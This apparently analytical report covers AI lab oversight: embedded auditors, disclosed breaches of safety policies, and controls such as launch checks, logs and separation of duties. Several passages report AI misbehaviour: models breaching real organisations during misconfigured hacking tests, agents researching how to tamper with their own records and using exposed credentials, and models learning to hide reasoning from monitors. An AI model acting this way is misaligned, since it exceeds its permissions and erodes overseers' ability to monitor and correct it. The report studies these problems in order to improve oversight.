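Labs often resist giving auditors access to their models, so it would help to know whether more data or compute can make up for limited access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it could use and how large the network was.

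The best mix of queries, network size and access to the model's internals depended on the task. More queries and a larger network helped the auditor estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, while access to the model's internals added little. In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the model's final prediction did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries it made, but it improved as it saw more of the model's internal layers.

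The third task was to spot lies by large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one of the model's internal layers scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access (0.90). But auditors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged 0.67 on new kinds.

The first two tasks used small classifiers trained on synthetic data, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models. The second task is the closest to checking for unreviewed deployments, because a lab could show auditors one model and serve another. Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could negotiate, with more data or compute making up for less access. This seems less promising for finding missing records, since more compute won't reveal a run that is absent from every list the auditor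 has. They say their method could cover documentation and logs, but they didn't test this.

### Evaluators inside the labs

The external investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how limited access can be. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

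Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company for longer periods. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. It cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

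Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, currently METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.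 Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

These assessments are a poor way to find unreviewed work, though they could reveal a lot about how models behave. OpenAI has already selected METR's run and the models and checkpoints that Apollo will see first, so the assessors aren't choosing their own sample from everything the company did. METR is better placed at Anthropic, where its team has access like an employee's and could plausibly ask for job records and notice a run that nobody had mentioned.

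### Disputes over money, publication and staff

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) stated that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

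Anthropic replies that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. Accenture is so large that Anthropic probably provides a much smaller share of its fees, but their joint business still gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

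Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

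Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if it reserves the right to redact at the outset. I think that goes too far, since an unredacted report could help someone steal or copy a model. Evaluators can limit the harm from redactions by explaining how each one affects their conclusions, which Apollo's terms allow.

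The dispute over contact with staff may matter most for finding unreviewed work. Chiodo argues that auditors need people more than documents, because a million files are as useless to them as none. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who knew about an unreviewed run couldn't discuss it with Apollo in confidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

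Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". The assessors' access is still well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

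Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, both warn that evaluators with employee-like access may become reluctant to criticise staff with whom they share an office and Friday drinks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but it would worry labs that already fear leaks to competitors.

### What governments can require

OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major labs signed the accord in September and committed to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the companies still have considerable control over what auditors see and publish.

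California's SB 53 is binding, but it requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger this requirement.

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can only request access to a model it knows about, so asking for cloud invoices and job records would be a better way to look for an unreviewed one.

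## How recorded breaches came to light

Labs, their partners and their staff have made only a few breaches public since 2022. In some, a company skipped a review. In others, a run or test went wrong for weeks or months before anyone reported it. In still others, people still disagree about whether the company broke a rule. Most came to light through employees, users or the companies' own later checks.

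### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that models above agreed capability thresholds go through a review before their "first release or downstream deployment", under a process dating from 2021.

In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. According to the story, the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

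Futurism's *Beta Busted* reports that users in India were describing the behaviour on Microsoft's public forum by late November 2022, more than two months before the chatbot launched in the West. OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee, who took the director Natasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a New Yorker passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Sam Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

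Microsoft has disputed that it tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. In 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*) that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". In 2024 spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the India tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it. The New Yorker nevertheless reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

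Former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell gave the same basic account in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She didn't think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026).

If these accounts are right, the public learned of the missing approval about 18 months after the forum complaints. OpenAI's own launch checks and compute ledger wouldn't have revealed this sooner, because Microsoft was running the model in its own product. The check had to be in Bing's serving system, which could have blocked any OpenAI model without a release decision signed by the joint board. Microsoft's administrators could still have exempted the test, so OpenAI would also have needed access to a tamper-evident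 log of which models Bing loaded. An outside auditor could have started from the forum complaints and asked Microsoft for the release decision.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey. With access to signed approval records, the directors wouldn't have had to rely on the chief executive's word.

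### Evaluations that ran three days late

Anthropic's 2024 breach was much smaller. It finished some evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. According to AI Productivity, the company disclosed the delay itself when it described the policy's first year, along with problems in how clearly it had specified certain assessments. Outsiders may therefore have learned of the delay up to about a year after it happened.

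The calculation that catches this is very simple:

*days overdue = today − date of last completed evaluation − permitted interval*

If a lab finished its last evaluations on 1 March and has 92 days until the next, the deadline is 1 June, and a lab that still hasn't run them on 4 June is three days overdue. Software could warn the evaluation team two weeks before the deadline. The completion date has to come from the signed test results, because a planned date in a calendar can pass without anyone running the tests.

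Most of the other mechanisms would have missed the delay. Hardware sensors and launch checks detect work that shouldn't be running, but here the problem was work that hadn't been finished. A serving system would catch it if the release decision expired on the day the new evaluations were due, but only by switching off a model that people were using. That seems excessive for three days, so a lab would probably want an alert first and a shutdown only after a longer delay.

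### Reasoning exposed to the reward signal

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers generally try to keep this text from affecting the reward, the score that guides reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out anything an overseer would object to. Monitoring that reads the reasoning, as OpenAI's does, would then become less reliable.

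In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical fault had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The same fault had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It was limited to office work, a small set of science and maths environments, and tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface.

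In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research pointed out that a separate, smaller fault had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding it. Instead, the larger fault went unnoticed for a long time and reached a third model.

Redwood Research thinks a check of 100 random episodes would probably have found it. The arithmetic strongly supports this. With 8% of episodes affected, a sample of 100 should contain about eight, and the chance that it contains none is:

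*0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02%*

Even a sample of 36 episodes would have a 95% chance of including one in which the scoring program received the reasoning. To notice the problem, the inspector would have to look at the exact text the program received and know that the reasoning shouldn't be there.

The smaller fault in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to find because it affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. A check of 100 episodes would have at most a 1% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance would require checking at least 30,000. But the affected episodes were concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood Research suggests focusing some checks on such influential stages. If all of them fell in the last 1% of the run and made up 0.01% of the total, they would be 1% of the episodes in that stretch, and checking about 300 episodes from it would give the same 95% chance.

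A program can also test for the fault without anyone reading transcripts. It takes a recorded episode, replaces only the reasoning with different text, and scores the episode again. If a scorer's results for the original episode normally vary by about 0.01, say from 0.71 to 0.70, and the altered episode gets 0.52, the reasoning is almost certainly affecting the score. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would take a couple of person-weeks.

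The mechanisms that compare runs with approvals would not have detected the fault. If it was already in the environment code when reviewers approved the run, the configuration hash would match, and the compute ledger and signatures would be in order. The lab would have to make the rescoring test a condition of launch and attach the result to the approval record. If each entry in a model registry includes the hash of the training code, engineers who later discover a faulty version can list within minutes every model trained with it.

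Redwood Research suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that the fault may have arisen because several groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that all of them hid the reasoning. In partial defence of Anthropic, it says that protecting readable reasoning wasn't a top priority because the company doesn't rely on it much in its risk reports. It also doesn't consider these incidents typical of the company's safety work.

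### Gaps in monitoring and sandboxes

The monitoring gap that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August 2026 wasn't clearly a breach, because no published rule required the company to monitor every run in which models used tools.

The disclosure came four weeks after OpenAI (2026) announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the timing doesn't establish that the attack exposed the gap. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, although the incident had underlined the urgency. OpenAI hasn't said how long the uncovered work had been running.

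A lab can find such a gap by comparing the list of jobs that the scheduler started with access to tools with the list of jobs that have sent data to the monitoring system. If the first list has 2,000 jobs and the second has 1,700 of them, the lab has 300 jobs to explain, and nobody has to judge in advance which ones are risky. A launch check wouldn't reveal the gap unless the approval record listed monitoring as a condition, because an unmonitored job can have a valid approval. OpenAI later cleared its research workloads one by one, which would be a natural time to add that condition.

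In a more serious failure, three Anthropic models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The tests went back to April, so up to four months passed between the first of them and the announcement.

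An approval record wouldn't have prevented this, since the evaluations could have been approved and still set up wrongly. Comparing the approved settings with the declared ones might not help either, since a mistake can leave open a connection that appears in neither, as in OpenAI's network breach in September. The lab has to test the connection itself, for example by having each sandbox try to reach an outside address before the model starts and cancelling the evaluation if the attempt succeeds. It can also compare outgoing traffic with a list of permitted destinations while the evaluation runs. OpenAI's monitoring caught the September breach within 15 minutes, which suggests that a well-placed alarm can cut detection time from months to minutes.

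However, a lab's alarms may not cover its contractors. Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, and blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. As with Bing in India, the evidence was probably on another company's machines. A lab that sends models to outside testers could require them to run the same connection test and return the signed result.

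### When people disagree about whether a rule applied

The main dispute in the India case was about what had happened, while critics and defenders of Anthropic mostly agree on the events in the Mythos Preview case and disagree about what the policy required.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and, after the 24-hour alignment review, made Mythos Preview available to its staff. If Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those already covered, the policy required it to publish a discussion of how that model changed its last risk report. The policy also contained the 30-day rule for internal models that pose significant extra risks.

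Anthropic published its risk discussion of Mythos on 7 April, when it announced that a limited set of organisations would get access to the model. Many of its launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post by an outside critic, argues that giving these partners the model was probably a public deployment, so Anthropic should have published the discussion before they got access.

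The critic's best evidence is Anthropic's own system card for the model. The card cites the rule on released models as the reason for publishing the discussion, even though the April release was also restricted. The model went to the launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations. If giving that group access was a public deployment, it is hard to see why giving some of the same companies earlier access wasn't.

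A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, and they couldn't. If so, neither release triggered the rule, and Anthropic published the discussion before it was required to. The awkward paragraph in the system card could be left over from an earlier card, or from a time when the company planned a general release. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "public" better than the critic's does. But it means the policy doesn't cover releases to selected outsiders, which is an odd omission for a company that releases models this way. Another commenter was impatient with both explanations and thought Anthropic should stop making commitments so ambiguous that it can back out of them.

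The critic was less sure about the 30-day rule. Staff had the model for 42 days before Anthropic published anything. If the company determined on 24 February that the model posed significant extra risk, the discussion was due around 25 March and appeared about 13 days late. If the company decided this on or after 9 March, or never did, it did not break the rule. The policy set no deadline for deciding. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and people can reasonably disagree about whether an increase from a very low level is significant.

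Outsiders could not have raised this before 7 April because the relevant dates weren't public. The critic then found the problem by comparing Anthropic's policy, system card, risk update and announcement, and credits Claude, Anthropic's own model, with identifying the issue about partners. The comparison used the same method as matching approvals to activity, but with published documents instead of logs.

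Better logs would have supplied exact dates. The serving system could show when a partner made the first request, and the release decision could show who approved the release, but neither can establish whether eleven partner organisations are "the public". A lab can require a signed determination before anyone gets access, with a short answer to each question in the policy. For Mythos Preview, it might have read "Public deployment: no, because access is limited to named partners." Reviewers could then challenge the reason while there was still time to change the plan. Software can block access if an answer is missing, though it can't judge whether the answer is right.

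At the Musk trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. The lawyer put this allegation to an expert witness, who had no role in establishing the facts. A signed determination on file might have settled this dispute too, by showing the court who decided that no review was necessary, and why.

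Some of the other cases also involved unclear rules. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, to training signals, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying the matter. A detector would have been useless until the company decided what it should detect.

### What a handful of disclosed cases can show

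One case is enough to show that a partner can put a model in front of users before the joint review, or that a training fault can pass from one model to the next. But the six known cases are very poor evidence of how often such things happen, because the list can't include breaches that nobody detected. Six known cases would be expected if there had been 12 breaches and half became public, but also if there had been 600 and 1% did.

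The six main cases can't be used to rank companies. Anthropic is involved in four of them, but it disclosed three of those itself, and the critic in the fourth worked from documents Anthropic had published. A company that publishes less would look better on this list even if it broke its rules more often.

The recorded delays in discovery are probably misleading too. They cover only breaches that somebody has found, so one that began in 2023 and is still secret doesn't count towards any average. The typical breach may therefore last longer than the recorded ones. Hardly any of the recorded cases involve deliberate concealment from colleagues, which could mean that it is rare or that deliberately hidden breaches are found less often than accidental ones.

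The public record also omits almost all the cases in which these controls worked. When a launch check refuses an unapproved job, the engineer files a request and nobody outside the company hears about it. Recorded breaches therefore can't show that the controls rarely work.

A lab could do better with its own data if it had two independent ways of finding breaches. Suppose its automated checks find 20 in a year and a separate random audit finds eight, four of which the checks had also found. The checks apparently catch about half of all breaches, so the estimated total is:

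*20 × 8 ÷ 4 = 40*

The lab knows of 24 breaches, which leaves an estimated 16 or so that it hasn't found. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations the same way. The estimate is too low if neither detection method can find some breaches, such as a training run on a rented cluster. It is also unreliable when there are too few breaches to measure the overlap between the two methods well. The public cases are too few, and depend too much on the companies' own disclosures, to be used for such an estimate.

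| Case | Rule | How it came to light | Delay before it was public | Control that could have caught it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Joint board reviews a model before release | User complaints, then OpenAI staff | About 18 months | Signed release decision, checked by Microsoft's servers | Detection |
| Anthropic's late evaluations | Finish evaluations every three months | Anthropic's account of the policy's first year | Up to about a year | Automatic deadline alert | Detection, with some unclear requirements |
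| Exposed reasoning | Keep reasoning away from the reward signal | Anthropic's risk update | Not known, but the fault affected three models | Rescoring test for every training environment | Detection, but definition for Opus 4 |
| Early access to Mythos Preview | Publish a risk discussion on public deployment | An outsider compared Anthropic's documents | Several weeks | Signed determination before anyone gets access | Definition |
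| OpenAI's unmonitored runs | None that covered every run with tools | OpenAI's statement of 18 August 2026 | Not known | Comparing jobs that use tools with monitored jobs | Definition |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | Keep tests away from real organisations | Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 | Up to four months | Connection test before launch, and traffic alerts | Detection |

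## Who can still get round the controls

Few of the recorded breaches involved concealment, so they are poor evidence of how well the controls would work against someone trying to avoid them. Even if a lab had installed everything described so far, from launch checks and hardware sensors to a tamper-evident log, five kinds of actor could still get unreviewed work through, mostly by using access they already have.

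| Actor | What the controls prevent | What they only record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried researcher | Launching a large run without approval | Loading a model under a wrong but plausible label | Harmful work in jobs small enough to be exempt |
| Team that reads a rule narrowly | Going over a numerical limit | The team's decision that it needed no review | A big change that no limit measures |
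| Platform administrator | Forging a reviewer's signature | Changes to the launch policy | Work on machines that don't write to the log |
| Executive | Launching without the required signatures | Exceptions and rule changes | Pressure on reviewers to sign |
| AI agent with staff credentials | Any launch that the check would refuse to the employee | The agent's actions, under the employee's name | Whether a person decided anything |

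### Researchers in a hurry

A researcher in a hurry may label a training job "evaluation" because evaluations don't need approval, and may half believe the label fits. The key log then records a permitted read. Hardware sensors might detect that the job is training, but they are weakest on small runs.

Labels are more reliable if software can check them. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on limiting staff access by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, recommends structured justifications, such as a ticket number, over free text. For example, Google's support staff can attach a case number when they open a customer's payment details, and a program confirms that the data belongs to the customer who opened the case. A lab could make every evaluation job cite a test request and compare the model in the request with the one the job loaded. Someone could still use a genuine request to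 hide other work, so the lab should also check whether the job ran much longer than such tests normally take.

### Teams that read the rule narrowly

Software can enforce a compute limit, but it can't determine whether a model is "significantly more capable". A team facing a two-week review has a reason to call its change a minor update, and may have a reasonable argument for doing so. If it does, the system records a signed decision that the change needed no review, and the launch matches its paperwork.

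Reviewers can check a random sample of these decisions. If a team signed 200 in a year and the reviewers disagree with 6 out of 30, the best estimate is that about 40 of the 200 were wrong. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 15 to 75, but even 15 would justify moving the decision to someone outside the team.

Gomez and colleagues point out that interviews and incident records can also reveal how teams bypass or reinterpret controls under pressure. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

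### Administrators and separation of duties

Platform administrators run the cluster, so they can change the launch check and the software on the machines. The other controls can constrain them only if other people run those controls. Separation of duties means dividing these powers so that nobody can both do something improper and hide it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes the rule that staff who administer access controls shouldn't also administer audit functions.

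In an AI lab, the three powers to keep apart are running the cluster, holding the approval keys and keeping the log:

| Powers held by one person | What stops working |
|---|---|
| Cluster and approval keys | They can approve their own run, and every later check passes because the signature is genuine |
| Cluster and log | They can start a run without approval and keep the launch out of the log |
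| Approval keys and log | They can sign an approval late and choose what auditors see about its timing |

Witnesses limit what a log administrator can do to old entries, but can't supply an entry that nobody wrote.

Google gives its cloud customers similar advice. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, recommend keeping the deployment policy, the list of approvers and the signed approvals in three separate projects, so that each can have its own permissions. Under their approach, development teams can also run their own checks while a central team controls the core policy. At a lab, the safety review should be part of the central policy, because a team that defines its own review could remove its requirements.

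Separation raises the number of people needed for a cover-up from one to two. NIST suggests rotating the people who approve actions together, to make collusion harder. Barrett and colleagues point out that requesters and approvers usually work on computers managed by the same central team, so an attacker who breaks into one can probably break into several. To counter this, Google has the requester confirm very risky actions on a separate, hardened phone. That doesn't stop a dishonest insider, so a second person still has to approve.

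Shared accounts undo much of the benefit of separation. If six administrators log in as the same user, the log records that the launch policy changed but not who changed it. Separation also can't reveal a machine that nobody connected to the log. To find one, the lab needs a chip inventory and invoices, ideally kept by finance staff who don't report to the platform team.

### AI agents with staff credentials

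Stix and colleagues include AI systems among those that may have privileged access to a lab's internal models. An agent that uses an engineer's credentials faces the same launch check as the engineer, so it can't start a large unapproved run either. But everything it does appears in the log under the engineer's name, and the engineer may not know about a job the agent has started. The lab can avoid this by giving each agent its own account, with narrower permissions and a named person responsible for it.

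Two-person approval can also fail unnoticed if the requester and the approver both leave routine requests to agents, because the agents may be copies of one model with the same blind spots. Approval keys should therefore stay on devices that work only when a person touches them.

Agents may also try to alter the evidence. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that about one in five of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 incident researched how to tamper with their own records. Labs should therefore store logs where no agent can reach them. Passwords need the same protection, since Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI found its agents had used exposed credentials.

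If other AI systems read the logs, someone has to check those systems too. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that automated auditing can lead to an "infinite regress" of tools that need oversight. A lab can limit the problem by planting known violations and counting how many the automated reader flags. If it flags 17 out of 20, it is probably missing about 15% of violations of that kind.

### Emergency overrides

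An emergency override lets staff skip a check when waiting would do more harm. Suppose an attacker gets past the safety filters on a lab's coding assistant at 3 a.m. Engineers have a fix, but the reviewers who must sign it are asleep. Without an override, the faulty filters would stay in service. Google also keeps its override as a backup in case the check fails and blocks deployments. NIST raises a similar concern about two-person approval where public safety depends on an immediate response.

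Training rarely involves emergencies like this. If the launch check wrongly stops a 10,000-chip run overnight, the lab wastes a lot of money, but nobody gets hurt. A lab could therefore reserve the quick override for restoring a service or tightening its safeguards, and require approval from an on-call senior reviewer for anything that starts new training.

A sensible override would work like this:

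1. The engineer cites an open incident and names the one action they need, such as loading version 7 of the filters.
2. The system writes a log entry, alerts the security team and the service's owners, and only then allows the action.
3. The permission expires after a few hours.
4. On the next working day, someone outside the team checks that the emergency was real, and reviewers examine whatever is still running.
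5. If they haven't approved it within three days, the service goes back to its last approved version.

The first step matters because a general override can open a session in which the engineer can type any command, and the log may show only that the session took place. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily defeat many tools that record such sessions.

The log should include every use of an emergency override, even an unnecessary one. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that the override leaves a log entry whether or not the deployment would have passed the normal check. This helps identify people who use the override out of habit. Google's own daily recheck of running jobs also looks for any started under emergency procedures, so a temporary fix is less likely to become permanent by neglect.

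At Google, teams usually review their own overrides, for example at a weekly meeting. Barrett and colleagues argue that peers have the context to notice when a colleague keeps using the override to reach something they don't need. A central team looks for attacks that spread across several teams. When someone skips a safety review, their peers may be working to the same deadline, so the safety reviewers should make the final judgement.

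To see whether people are overusing the override, the lab can track a simple rate:

*override rate = overrides ÷ all launches and deployments*

Suppose a lab has 3,000 launches and deployments a month and normally sees 12 overrides, a rate of 0.4%. Chance alone would make the monthly count vary between about 5 and 19, so 16 overrides wouldn't be a warning sign. A month with 45, or 1.5%, would almost certainly reflect a real change.

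The lab's response should depend on the reasons people gave for the overrides. If 30 of the 45 cite the same slow evaluation system, the lab needs a faster one. Barrett and colleagues treat a repeated need for the override on one task as a sign that the normal system lacks a safe way to do it. If the overrides cluster in the week before a release and the reasons are vague, managers are probably using them to meet the date. Staff can also get so used to overrides that they stop treating them as exceptional. A fall to zero is also worth investigating, because the work may have moved somewhere with no check to override.

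### Chips the lab doesn't run

All five actors can also benefit from computers that someone else operates. NIST notes that an organisation can directly protect information only while the information is inside its own systems. Before releasing any, the organisation should use inspections, tests or contracts to find out whether the recipient's protections are adequate. The recipient can use different methods as long as they enforce the same policy.

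A lab that rents machines from a partner cloud can often install its own scheduler, launch check and key service on them. The lab has much less control when the partner runs the model in its own product, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. It then has to use the contract to secure the signed release decisions and log access that OpenAI would have needed in India.

Contractors usually need less access, so the lab can give them less. A testing firm, for example, can often work through an interface on the lab's servers without holding the model weights. The remaining gap is the firm's own test environment, which the lab's launch check can't inspect. That environment was the weak point in the incident Meta disclosed in August.

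An acquired company may be the easiest of these to overlook, because it arrives with its own clusters, accounts and models, none of which are in the lab's records. If it has 3,000 of the example chips, running them at 35% utilisation yields about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, nearly half of M7's pretraining compute. Lees and Chuvakin suggest writing policies for a whole part of an organisation, so that new projects are covered automatically. Such policies will cover the acquired clusters only after those clusters join the organisation's systems. Until then, the lab should keep its frontier weights off the clusters and set a date by which every inherited model must have a registry entry.

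### What the controls cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. On the 20,000-chip cluster discussed earlier, the launch check applies to 400 jobs a month. If approval takes an average of two working days, those jobs wait a total of 800 working days a month, although teams can plan around much of this.

The check will also refuse some valid jobs, for example because someone forgot to update an approver's key. A false refusal rate of 3% would mean 12 such jobs a month. The chips can do other work in the meantime, so the refusals mostly affect researchers, who have to work out what went wrong. Barrett and colleagues recommend self-service explanations of refusals or quick access to support. They describe these problems but don't measure them, so it is hard to predict how much a frontier lab would lose.

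A lab can find many false refusals in advance by running the check in dry-run mode, which records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Google did this when it introduced its deployment checks. According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google's operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, so Google now typically enforces the rules on new projects almost immediately. An AI lab could likewise enforce the check almost immediately on new clusters and use a longer dry run on old ones.

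The most damaging side effect of the controls is that people move their work to avoid them. Barrett and colleagues warn that staff without a good place to test will test in production and get round the controls there. In the earlier example, exempt jobs used about 10% of the declared compute. If that rose to 18% within three months of the launch check starting, the lab should suspect that researchers were reshaping their work to avoid the check, though they might also just be running more small experiments.

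Making the exempt systems less useful for risky work is better than policing every job on them. If exempt machines can't get the key to any frontier model, researchers can move ordinary experiments there without much risk.

### When leaders change the rule

An executive can respond to these costs by approving an exception, which the system can log like an override. The log won't show whether the reviewer who signed felt able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager or someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and independently auditing some or all approvals of a given type.

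The strongest objection to this approach is that leaders can lawfully relax the lab's own policy instead of seeking an exception, which leaves no breach to detect. Anthropic relaxed its rules when it lengthened its evaluation interval and when it excluded more insiders from its security standard. Both changes may have been sensible, but a system that compares activity with the current rules would not flag anything they newly allowed. Executives can't change legal thresholds this way, but many reviews exist only because the lab promised them.

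A rule change does leave a record if the lab logs it, and boards and auditors can ask about it. OpenAI has published a procedure for updating its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its safety, security and legal heads or its executives can propose updates, and the legal team oversees the process. Representatives of the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee and of OpenAI Ireland's board see material updates. The company then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

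Presenting changes to the directors "for oversight" is a useful but fairly weak safeguard, because the text doesn't require them to agree. OpenAI could also release a model under a new rule weeks before the public learned that the rule had changed. A stricter lab could require a director's signature and delay each relaxation until 30 days after notice, so that nobody could loosen a rule for a model already waiting for release.

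Boards also need to know what a policy change does in practice. If the lab keeps every version of its launch policy, it can check new jobs against old versions. Suppose the check admitted 1,200 jobs this quarter, and last quarter's policy would have refused 90 of them. The directors can then ask about those 90 jobs without interpreting two versions of the policy.

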